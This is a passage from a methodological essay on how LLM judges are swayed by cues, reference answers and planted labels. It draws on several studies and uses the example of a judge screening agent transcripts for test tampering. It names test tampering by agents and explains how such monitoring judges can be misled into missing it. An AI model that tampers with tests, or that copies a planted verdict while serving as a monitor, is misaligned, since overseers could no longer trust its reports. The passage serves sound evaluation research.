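If the judge copies correct cues at the same rate, copying alone would produce agreement of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88 = 91%. That accounts for 3 of the 7 points. The other 4 may come from the judge actually using the answer.

They may also come from copying that varies between items. On a transcript that the blind judge gets wrong, the wrong cue states the verdict the judge would have given anyway, so the wrong-cue arm cannot detect copying there. The estimate of 25% therefore describes only the 88% of transcripts that the judge gets right without a cue. If the judge copies on 58% of the remaining 12%, copying alone accounts for the full 7 points that correct cues add. The average copying rate is then 29%, which is also the gap between agreement with correct cues (95%) and with wrong ones (66%).

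This kind of uneven copying is likely. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, changing the prompt flipped 30% of the verdicts a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The agreement figures alone are compatible with anything from 0 to 7 points of real use.

Examining what the judge did can narrow this range. Brown and colleagues had three models compare each judge's cued and blind runs wherever the cue had corrected a wrong verdict. The models attributed 33% of these corrections to a new check that the blind run had skipped, 29% to deference without new evidence, and 38% to a fresh reading of the same evidence. These attributions are suggestive at best, because they are also language-model judgments.

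The estimate improves with more than two labels, because a wrong cue can name a different label from the one the judge would mistakenly choose without it. The evaluator then replaces *e* in the formula with the rate at which the blind judge gives the wrong label that the cue names.

A change in a judge's score is not enough to establish copying. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) examined judges that assess whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Flipping the label in the prompt moved the judge's score by more than 2 points in 53–99% of pairs, but not consistently towards the new label. The paper describes this as strong dependence on the label, but does not call it anchoring on that evidence alone.

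### The harmful flip rate

Brown and colleagues measure the damage with the harmful flip rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. In the example it is 22 / 88, or 25%, the same as the copying rate, provided that a wrong cue never corrects a wrong verdict.

The measure counts only verdicts that were correct without the cue. A cue cannot spoil a verdict that was already wrong, so including those verdicts would make less accurate judges look harder to mislead. Suppose a false note spoils a quarter of each of two judges' correct verdicts. If one judge is right 90% of the time without the note and the other 60%, the note spoils 22.5% of all the first judge's verdicts but only 15% of the second's, even though both are equally easy to mislead.

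In Brown and colleagues' procedure, the judge assesses each item three times without a cue, and the majority answer counts as its blind verdict. It then assesses the item three more times with a cue that contradicts that verdict. The cue can cause the judge to flip its verdict, which is harmful if the blind verdict was right and helpful if it was wrong.

Overall agreement with the labels can stay almost the same even when a judge changes many verdicts, because harmful and helpful flips cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 159 of its 978 verdicts, but its agreement only moved from 74.7% to 75.1%. It made 78 harmful flips on the 731 items where it had first agreed with the labels, and 81 helpful flips on the 247 where it had disagreed.

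The study's highest harmful flip rate, 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, is imprecise because it comes from only 47 items, 36 of which flipped. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 86%.

### Noise and a paired test

A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the versions of four judges, set their temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero and ran every item ten times. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran 50 trials per question and found a mean flip rate of 14%. It estimates that a majority vote over 11 trials would cut the wrong outcomes in a 100-comparison benchmark from about 14 to about 5.

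The blind arm therefore has to run at least twice. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain repeat from the share that change under the cue, and call the difference the excess. One of their typed decision models, Solar Decide, changed 9.5% of its verdicts on a repeat. If 12% changed under a cue, the excess would be 2.5 percentage points. They call the effect a bias only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 points.

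The correction can reverse a comparison. The typical typed decision model appeared more robust than the typical language-model judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests before the correction, but in only three after it.

The harmful flip rate needs the same care because it includes only items that the judge got right in the blind run. If the blind judge gets a transcript right in 60% of runs, that transcript may be included, and the judge then has a 40% chance of getting it wrong in the next run even without a cue. A second blind run on the selected items shows how many "harmful flips" occur by chance. Using the majority verdict from three runs reduces this problem but does not remove it.

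To test whether a cue changes accuracy, the evaluator should compare verdicts item by item. McNemar's test ignores every item on which the judge is right in both arms or wrong in both. If *h* verdicts go from right to wrong and *g* from wrong to right, a cue with no net effect should split them about evenly, and the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(h-g)^2}{h+g}$$

When few verdicts change, an exact test gives the probability that a fair coin would split them between better and worse at least as unevenly. Suppose agreement on 200 transcripts rises from 88% to 91%, a net gain of six. The *p*-value is 0.03 if six verdicts improved and none got worse, but 0.33 if 16 improved and 10 got worse. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies the same idea to judges that look for bias in text containing noise, by testing whether new findings of bias outnumber those that disappear.

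McNemar's test detects only net change. Sonnet's 78 harmful and 81 helpful flips nearly cancel out, and the difference would not be significant, so the evaluator must also compare the total number of flips with the number that occur when the judge is rerun with nothing changed. Ten runs of one transcript count as one item, and the evaluator should combine them before testing.

Regression can estimate several influences on a grade at once. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models a grade as a function of the grader and features of the item, such as its length, and gives an uncertainty for each effect. An evaluator could add the experimental arm as a predictor and let its effect differ between positives and negatives.

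### Why each class needs its own count

Suppose only 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain tampering. The judge finds 6 of them without the expected answer in its prompt and 9 with it. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 90%, but overall agreement rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

The follow rate has the same weakness. In the wrong-cue arm, 990 prompts contain a clean transcript with a "tampered" cue, and only 10 contain a tampered transcript with a "clean" cue. A judge that always copied "clean" and never copied "tampered" would miss all ten tampered transcripts, but the six extra misses would raise the pooled follow rate by only 0.6 points. The laboratory therefore needs separate figures for tampered and clean transcripts.

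In Brown and colleagues' experiments, false notes that a run had failed overturned 36% of GPT-OSS-120B's correct verdicts on successful runs, while false notes that a run had succeeded overturned 13% of its correct verdicts on failed runs. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 23% and 28%. Which type of false note overturned a larger share of correct verdicts depended on the judge and also varied with the dataset.

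Ten positives are too few to test whether a correct cue improves the judge's verdicts. The blind judge missed four, so the cue can fix at most four verdicts, and even four fixes with no losses give a *p* of 0.125 in the exact test. The laboratory should collect far more positives than a random sample would contain, perhaps 200 tampered and 200 clean transcripts. It can estimate sensitivity and specificity from these and then calculate precision at the real prevalence.

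Pairing each tampered transcript with a clean version of the same run also helps. *trajectory-judge* (2026) warns that without such pairs, high sensitivity can make a judge seem to detect tampering when it doesn't. For instance, a judge that flags every long transcript will catch the long tampered ones, and only by checking whether it also flags the clean versions can we tell that it is responding to length.

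### Wrong labels for audio judges

In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran three of the four arms on six models that accept audio. The main task was to name the emotion in each of 240 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences, with 30 clips for each of eight emotions. A second task was to identify which of four languages was spoken in a clip.

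In the reference test, the prompt supplied a label along with the audio. For the wrong-cue arm, a fixed scheme assigned each label a different, wrong one, and the researchers placed it in one of four positions: before the question, after it, in the system instruction, or in a hint within the rubric. Their follow rate is

$$RF = \Pr[\hat{y} = r \mid r \neq y]$$

where *ŷ* is the verdict, *r* the supplied label and *y* the true one. The table gives the results for emotion. The second and third columns show accuracy, and the last four show how often the judge followed a wrong label.

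| Judge | Audio only | True label supplied | Wrong: before | Wrong: after | Wrong: system | Wrong: rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
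| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

GPT-Audio gives the right emotion label 29% of the time from audio alone, and almost always when the prompt includes the true label. Copying can explain this whole gain, because when the rubric contains a wrong label, GPT-Audio gives that label 99% of the time.

Gemini-3-Flash is a less clear case. If its blind errors are spread evenly over the seven wrong emotions, the formula gives a copying rate of 55–84%, depending on the position. Copying alone would then produce 76–91% accuracy with the true label, but the observed accuracy is 96%. The extra accuracy could come from real use of the label, or from heavier copying on clips that are hard for Gemini. Park and colleagues report only one accuracy per judge with the true label, so we can't compare the figures position by position.

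How often the models copied wrong labels depended heavily on where the labels appeared. GPT-Audio followed the same wrong labels 54 percentage points more often when they were in the rubric than when they came after the question. The rubric was also the most influential position for both Qwen models, while for Gemini it was the system instruction. An evaluator who tests only one position could therefore miss most of the copying.

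To compare tasks with different numbers of labels, *K*, Park and colleagues rescale the follow rate:

$$\widetilde{RF} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{RF - \frac{1}{K-1}}{1 - \frac{1}{K-1}}\right)$$

By this measure, only Audio-Flamingo-3 follows wrong labels on the language task, but the correction is too strong. A judge would reach a rate of 1/(*K* − 1) if it were always wrong and spread its errors evenly. GPT-Audio identifies the language of 99% of clips unaided, so it should almost never name a particular wrong language by chance. It followed the wrong label in the rubric 27% of the time, but the rescaling reduces that rate to zero, as it does Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's 18%.

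Audio-Flamingo-3, too, identifies 99% of languages from audio alone, yet it followed 89% of the wrong labels in the rubric.

In another test, the prompt included a text description of the clip, with a label attributed to a classifier. When that label was wrong, five of the six judges named the right emotion at most 10% of the time, even though they had the audio. On the language task, four of the six stayed near 100%. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy this kind of label when they cannot check it against the sound. The results fit that conclusion, but two tasks are limited evidence for it. The researchers also had judges compare two clips in both orders. When the clips were joined into one recording, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position every time and so scored exactly 50%.

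The study has no placebo arm and no confidence intervals for the reference test. It counts unreadable replies as not following the cue. Only 10% of Voxtral's replies on language were readable, so its low follow rates there are meaningless. Repeated runs at a higher temperature changed the classifier-label results by less than 4 points, but the study has no such check for the reference test. The eight emotions are equally common in the clips, so an overall follow rate is a fair summary for emotion, though it would not be for tampering.

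## Experiments that show judges the expected answer

Park and colleagues put the label itself into the prompt. Ordinary evaluations usually give the judge something less direct, such as a correct solution to the task, a reference answer, or comments from people who have reviewed the output. The judge must still work out a verdict from this material, so higher agreement may partly reflect better judgment. Four studies measured how such material changes a judge's verdicts, and two of them also tested incorrect material.

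### A correct solution in the prompt

The largest of the four is AgentJudgeBench. Verma and colleagues, at the software company ServiceNow, generated 3,808 tasks in which an agent has 8 to 19 software tools and must call two to five of them in a suitable order. Each task has a correct trace, a list of calls that solves it, and comes in easy, medium and hard versions, which differ in how vaguely the user words the request. Five models, the generators, attempted the tasks. Six judges then marked every attempt both with and without the correct trace in the judge's prompt.

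The program that checks attempts against the trace scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on four aspects: choice of tools, parameter names, order of calls and coverage of the request. The judges scored the same four aspects, but only as 0, 0.5 or 1. Alignment is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the program's.

| Judge | Alignment with trace | Without trace | Change | Order score only, with trace | Order score only, without |
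|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 85.6 | +3.5 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.6 | 85.6 | +3.0 | 82.9 | 79.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8 | 85.6 | +0.2 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.6 | 84.8 | −0.2 | 86.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9 | 86.4 | −1.5 | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 86.1 | −3.9 | 64.2 | 80.4 |

These averages cover the three difficulties and the four open-weight generators, and they reproduce the study's headline figures. With the fifth generator, GPT-5.4, included, Gemini's loss is 3.6 points and GPT-5.4's is 1.2. The losses of Gemini and GPT-5.4 come almost entirely from the order score. The trace raised GPT-OSS-20B's alignment on order by 7 points and lowered its alignment on the choice of tools by 11, so its average changed very little.

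It seems odd that a correct answer should make a judge worse. Part of the explanation is that alignment rewards a judge for finding no fault. A judge that gave full marks to every attempt would have an alignment equal to the generator's own average score. For the strongest generator, Llama-3.3-70B, that would have been hard to beat:

| Difficulty | Full marks for everything | Six judges without trace | QwQ-32B with trace | Gemini with trace |
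|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.1 | 94.5–95.7 | 96.6 | 90.5 |
| Medium | 92.5 | 90.7–92.2 | 93.6 | 86.5 |
| Hard | 84.5 | 83.3–84.6 | 87.5 | 82.2 |

Without the trace, no judge beat a baseline of always giving full marks by more than 0.1 points on this generator's attempts. Judges beat the baseline by more when the generator was weak. On hard tasks attempted by SmolLM3-3B, the judges reached 69–73%, while always giving full marks would reach 65.5%. Verma and colleagues report that on hard tasks without the trace, all six judges converge on roughly 77–82% whatever their size, which they call a structural ceiling. Much of that score reflects the share of marks the generators had earned, which a judge could match by always giving full marks.

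As with the tampering judge that never flags anything, a judge that starts deducting marks when errors are scarce loses alignment unless its deductions are accurate. Many of Gemini's deductions were inaccurate. On the easy tasks attempted by Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini's scores with the trace were off by 9.5 points on average. The attempts had lost only 3.9 points, so marks that were too generous can account for at most 3.9 points of that error. At least 5.6 points must come from marks that were too low.

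Verma and colleagues blame "over-anchoring", but they describe it in two opposite ways. In the main text, the judge follows the trace's order too strictly and penalises other sequences that would work equally well. The program is just as strict about order, though, so a judge that did this would usually move closer to the program's scores. In the appendix, the three worked cases show Gemini being too lenient. In one of them a user asks about the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life, and the agent never makes the call for the shelf life. The program gives 0.67 for order, while Gemini gives 1 with the trace and 0.5 without it. (Even without the trace Gemini missed the real fault, and objected to a supposedly redundant call instead.)

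These three cases come from a set of 1,322 that Verma and colleagues selected because Gemini was too generous when given the trace but not without it. Because of that selection, the set cannot show whether the trace usually made Gemini more lenient. The arithmetic above shows that leniency was not the main effect on the easy tasks.

The program's marks are open to question too. In another worked example, an agent has to make two independent calls and then combine their results. It makes the two calls in the opposite order from the trace, and the program gives the agent 0.33 for order. QwQ-32B gives the agent 1 with or without the trace, which looks like the better mark.

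To validate the program, Verma and colleagues had people review its 480 scores on 120 hard tasks, with one annotator per task. The annotators accepted 92.7% of the scores, but they saw the program's scores before deciding whether they agreed, so they too had been shown the expected answer. The figures in the follow-up comparison between judges and human verdicts are also inconsistent. Correcting the 35 scores the annotators disputed can change a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points, but four judges' reported alignment falls by more than that, Gemini's by 10.2.

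### A trace from another task

To find out how the judges used the trace, Verma and colleagues replaced it with one from a different task whose calls had the same pattern of dependencies. They did this for two judges and one generator, Llama-3.3-70B. The last column below repeats the figures from the main experiment, which should match the column for the correct trace.

| Judge | Difficulty | No trace | Correct trace | Wrong trace | Correct trace, main experiment |
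|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 95.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| | Medium | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| | Hard | 84.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 95.7 | 90.7 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| | Medium | 92.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| | Hard | 84.6 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 82.2 |

On medium and hard tasks, Gemini's alignment was the same with the wrong trace as with the correct one. Verma and colleagues conclude that this "confirms pure anchoring", meaning that Gemini anchors to any reference, regardless of the reference's content.

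The result fits better with the opposite reading, that the content of the trace hardly mattered. If Gemini had anchored to a trace from an unrelated task, it would have found mismatched tool calls almost every time, and its alignment on easy tasks would have dropped to a few per cent instead of the 92.5% observed. Something in the prompt with a trace made Gemini mark more harshly, but apparently not the list of calls.

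The effect may have come from the mere presence of a block headed "expected tool calls" or from the wording around it, because the two prompts differ in more than the trace. The version with a trace tells the judge to treat the program as the ground truth and to check that all required tools are present, while the version without one tells it to accept any tool that could plausibly help. Wording alone can have an effect of this size. When Verma and colleagues replaced their structured prompt with a free-form one, Qwen3-32B's alignment on the same generator fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points, although a second pairing of judge and generator showed a smaller and less consistent effect. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to run the prompt that normally carries a trace with the trace removed or replaced by a harmless placeholder.

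Two further problems limit what the control can show. Equal averages can hide changes that cancel out, and Verma and colleagues do not report how many individual scores changed. The match on hard tasks is also doubtful. In the main experiment, Gemini reached 82.2% on hard tasks with the correct trace, 3.3 points more than in the control, with a 95% confidence interval of only about ±0.6 points. If 82.2% is the right figure, the content did matter on hard tasks. Only the result on medium tasks, where the two experiments agree, solidly supports the idea that Gemini ignored the content.

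The same discrepancy affects QwQ-32B's results. By the main experiment's figures, the correct trace added 3.1 points on hard tasks and the wrong trace added almost nothing, as expected if the judge used a relevant reference and ignored an irrelevant one. By the control's figures, the correct trace added only 0.2 points.

### References that are plausible but wrong

A trace from another task is easy to disregard because it lists tools unrelated to the request, but a nearly correct reference is harder to dismiss. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of reference, as well as correct references and no reference.

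Krumdick and colleagues commissioned 160 business and finance questions from professionals in the field, who also wrote the reference answers. Each question took about an hour. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues had used in 2023. GPT-4 had written MT-Bench's reference answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent, so Krumdick and colleagues corrected them. Six models answered all the questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. After dropping the answers on which the markers reached no verdict, the researchers compared the remaining labels with the verdicts of five judges, taking each judge's majority verdict from five runs.

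Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge was able to answer from those it was not. The figures are Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge marks one answer at a time:

| Judge | Question it could answer, no reference | Same, expert's reference | Question it could not answer, no reference | Same, expert's reference |
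|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that a judge could not answer itself, its unaided verdicts were little better than chance, and a correct reference brought them to moderate or good agreement. The margins of error are wide, up to 0.14 either way, but all five judges show the same pattern. (Kappa also depends on how common correct answers are, so it is safer to compare the columns with and without a reference than the two kinds of question.)

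The judge still has to compare these references with the answers, so they are not leaks, but a judge validated with references may fail without them. GPT-4o would fall from 0.81 to 0.16 on the questions it cannot answer, and an evaluator who looked only at the validation would not know about the drop.

Using the judge's own answer as the reference doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from two options on questions it could not answer itself, its kappa fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 judged better with its own reference, but on problems it could solve.

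Krumdick and colleagues then varied the quality of the reference. They edited the experts' references so that the style stayed the same but the final answer became wrong, and they also tried references belonging to other questions. Pooled over the five judges, on questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was:

- 0.69 with the expert's reference;
- 0.61 with an answer by GPT-4o that people had checked;
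- 0.50 with a reference for another question;
- 0.46 with no reference;
- 0.21 with the plausible wrong reference.

The irrelevant reference had almost no effect, while the plausible wrong one reduced the judges' agreement to less than half of its level without a reference, mostly because they rejected correct answers. If the same holds for agents' tool calls, a trace from another task is too weak a test of whether wrong references mislead Gemini and QwQ-32B. A trace for the same task with one call missing or two calls swapped would be a better test.

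The fall to 0.21 overstates how easily a wrong reference misleads the judges, because a judge told to mark against a reference should reject an answer that contradicts it. A judge that always followed this instruction would have a kappa near zero, since hardly any answer would match the altered reference. The judges still accepted some answers. Krumdick and colleagues attribute most of these acceptances to faulty reasoning, such as a claim that the answer and the reference agreed, but in some cases the judge identified the reference as wrong and disregarded it.

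### Correct references that raise false alarms

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when the task has many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of news summaries in which human annotators had labelled the faulty sentences. Depending on the condition, the judge also saw the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both, or neither.

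| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Correct reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Balanced accuracy is the same measure as Dorner and colleagues' balanced agreement, and 0.5 is chance. Showing the judge the article made it useful by stopping most of its false alarms, but showing it the reference summary brought most of them back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated every sentence without a counterpart in the reference as unsupported, even though two good summaries of one article can include different facts. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same numbers. But the study covers only one judge and one set of articles, and a small language model decided whether each of the judge's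 complaints referred to a labelled fault.

The result was the reverse for questions with a single right answer. On pairs of correct and invented answers from the HaluEval dataset, the same judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 when its prompt included the right answer, and 0.852 when it included the background text containing that answer. Part of this advantage comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the one in the prompt.

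Looking for test tampering is more like judging the news summaries, because there are many honest ways to repair a program, and some involve legitimate changes to a test. If a laboratory showed the judge one exemplary clean run next to each transcript, the judge might therefore flag more honest runs for differing from the example.

Irrelevant material can have a similar effect. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge source passages from another question, it found more of the marked errors (76%, up from 61%), but its unfounded complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The correct passages reduced unfounded complaints to 7.5 and raised the share of errors found to 92%. The judge made more complaints when it had something to compare the answer with, even if the comparison made no sense, which may also be why Gemini 2.5 Pro graded agents more harshly when it had an unrelated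 trace.

### An expected answer that the judge supplies itself

Even when the prompt contains no reference answer, a judge can work out an expected answer itself and compare the output with it. In another test on HaluEval, Kumar and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash an answer either alone or with its question. The judge's balanced accuracy was 14.5 points higher without the question, although they had predicted it would do worse.

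The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when the prompt included the question, 20% when it contained the answer alone, and 15% when it included the background text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and use it as a reference, so that a correct answer looked wrong if the judge's own was mistaken.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges grade poorly on questions they cannot answer. But the wording of the two prompts also differed, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the question. It is also surprising that balanced accuracy was roughly 0.79 when the judge saw only the answer, because a judge can seldom tell whether an answer is true without knowing the question. The invented answers in this dataset may have a recognisable style.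 If so, including the question could have lowered accuracy by distracting the judge from that style.

The two figures together imply that the question increased the share of wrong answers found by only about 5 percentage points but increased the false-alarm rate by 34. That does more harm than good in a balanced test set, and the harm is greater when the behaviour is rare. Among the 10,000 transcripts of the tampering example, the judge would find about 5 more of the 100 cases and raise nearly 3,400 more false alarms.

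A judge that looks for tampering needs to see the agent's task, so evaluators cannot leave the question out. The likely failure is that the judge works out its own solution to the programming task and then treats an unfamiliar but honest solution as suspicious. Evaluators can test for this by checking whether the judge's false alarms are concentrated on tasks it cannot solve.

### Agreement between judges

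When labels are scarce, evaluators often take agreement among judges as a sign that their verdicts are sound. Material in the prompt or an instruction given to every judge can also distort the agreement rate. In AgentJudgeBench, two judges gave identical scores in 92.6% of cases without the trace and 79.1% with it. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the no-trace prompt, which instructs judges to give full marks unless they see a clear violation.

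The prompt with a trace contains nearly the same instruction, so the default alone cannot explain the difference. The trace probably gives judges reasons to depart from the default. Without it, they rarely find any, and they agree because they all give full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed least of any pair when shown the trace, and their agreement rose from 70% to 90% when it was removed.

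Kappa, which should discount agreement of this kind, also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56. These values imply that chance agreement rose from roughly 64% to 83%, so the default accounts for much, but not all, of the increase in agreement. The judges may also have agreed on the few violations blatant enough to notice without a trace. But their consensus did not make them accurate. On hard tasks without the trace, a jury of all six reached 79.5% alignment, and the best single judge reached 79.8%.

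Verma and colleagues also tried a default of half marks on the hard tasks without the trace. Alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest open-weight generators, and by 1 point or less for the other three. A default of full marks lowers alignment when attempts are often wrong, but has little effect when most are right. In a tampering screen, the instruction "answer clean unless the evidence is unmistakable" would work much like the line "no misbehaviour expected", and judges given that instruction would also agree with one another.

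For *PrivacyAlign*, annotators recruited through the online platform Prolific read pairs of responses by agents that handle private data, and marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task required. Four judges then assessed new responses to the same tasks, with and without these annotations in the prompt. With the annotations, the average kappa between two judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

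A second test checked how much of the increased agreement reflected greater accuracy. On 60 responses that the researchers had labelled themselves, showing judges annotations of the other response in the pair raised their average kappa with the researchers' labels from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions. The gain for leaks was 0.09, compared with a gain of 0.24 in the judges' agreement with one another in the first test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different responses, but it suggests that much of the increased agreement came from reading the same annotations.

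### Annotations of the response under review

In a further condition of the test on 60 responses, the prompt also included the annotators' labels for the response the judge had to assess. This comes close to showing the judge its expected answer. The instructions described the labels as guidance and not as ground truth.

| Judge | Leaks: none | Leaks: other response | Leaks: both | Omissions: none | Omissions: other response | Omissions: both |
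|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Annotators' majority label | | | 0.62 | | | 0.39 |

The change from "none" to "other response" cannot come from copying a label for the response under review, because the prompt doesn't include that label. The researchers prefer this comparison because it is the better guide to real use, where the judge assesses responses that nobody has annotated. The change from "other response" to "both" combines the effect of copying with the effect of anything else the judge learns from the annotators' comments.

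For omissions, the two smaller judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4-mini, seem to have relied partly on copying the annotators' labels. Annotations of the other response had no effect on their kappa, whereas annotations of the response being judged raised it by 0.18 and 0.15 respectively. But copying the majority label every time would have given a kappa of 0.39, and all four judges scored higher, so they must have done more than copy, perhaps by weighing the annotators' written reasons or overruling some of the labels.

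On leaks, by contrast, GPT-5.5's kappa fell from 0.67 when it saw annotations of the other response to 0.59 when it also saw the annotators' labels for the response it was judging. The annotators' own kappa was 0.62, and a judge that is better than its annotators can get worse by deferring to them. With 60 responses, though, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so this drop could easily be chance.

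None of the four studies tests how seeing the expected label affects a judge's detection of a rare behaviour. That would require judging the same items twice, once with the label shown and once blind. About half of the answers in Krumdick and colleagues' set are correct, and HaluEval pairs each correct answer with an invented one, so wrong answers are common in both. The omissions in *PrivacyAlign* are the closest to a rare behaviour, since annotators marked them on 16.5% of responses. If they are equally common among the 60 test responses, the kappas for omissions depend on about ten positives.

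The labels for omissions are also unreliable. Two annotators agreed on 75.8% of responses, almost as often as for leaks (78.4%), but their kappa was only 0.12, compared with 0.56 for leaks. The researchers attribute the low kappa mainly to the base rate, but the annotators also disagreed about which responses had omissions. Based on these figures, when one annotator marked an omission, another marked it too only about 27% of the time, compared with 16.5% expected by chance. A judge that copied one annotator's labels would therefore disagree with another annotator about most of the omissions it marked.

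## Experiments that plant a label, a score or a reviewer's note

A reviewer's remark that a run "looks clean" gives the judge a verdict without evidence, unlike a reference answer, which the judge can compare with the output. Several research groups have planted such verdicts in judges' prompts. The planted verdicts are mostly false or random, which makes it easier to tell whether a judge is copying the verdict or judging better.

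### Claimed majorities and invented citations

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early set of such tests, called CALM. A judge compares two answers, one of which is better. The bandwagon test adds a sentence to the instructions claiming that, say, 90% of people prefer the worse answer. The authority test adds an invented citation to the worse answer. The result is the share of verdicts that stay the same after these additions.

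That measure counts every verdict that changes by chance as bias. Lukassen and colleagues also point out that CALM's data always show the better answer first, so a judge that prefers the first answer looks accurate. In October 2026 they repeated nine of the twelve tests, shuffling the order of the answers and subtracting the verdict changes due to chance. They used two judges from 2024, five from 2026 (among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and eight typed decision models. They expanded the bandwagon test to 1,756 prompts, with claimed majorities of 60% to 90%. In the authority test they also put the citation on the better answer, because a citation may raise doubt instead of lending authority.

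Several typed decision models sided with the answer that most people were said to prefer. Overall, the typed models were more biased than the language-model judges of 2026, which hardly changed their verdicts even when the answers swapped places. A bias catalogued in 2024 may therefore be weaker in a newer judge, so old results can help decide which biases to test for but cannot replace the tests.

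### Labels on two equally good summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* covers five small open-weight judges, which chose the better of two summaries or called a tie. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a judge had little reason to prefer either summary. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

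- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** summary 1 carries the label of a language model, and summary 2 that of an older program that extracts sentences. (Where one model wrote both, the second label is actually false.)
- **Flipped:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides under flipped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

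The main measure, label-anchoring in outcomes (LAO), is the share of all movement away from the blind verdicts that goes towards the side the label favours:

$$\text{LAO} = \frac{\text{gain of the favoured side}}{\text{gain of the favoured side} + \text{gain of the other side} + \text{gain in ties}}$$

The measure counts only increases, so a side that loses votes contributes zero. It also ignores the size of the shift. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.77 on a shift of about one percentage point with the most robust of the study's three prompts.

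With a prompt that asks directly for a verdict, LAO is 1.00 for all five judges under the true labels and about 0 for all five under the flipped ones. At first sight the judges trust true labels and see through false ones. But nothing in two summaries by the same model could tell a judge which set of labels was true. The raw counts suggest something else. They give the share of 1,000 pairs in which each judge chose summary 1:

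| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
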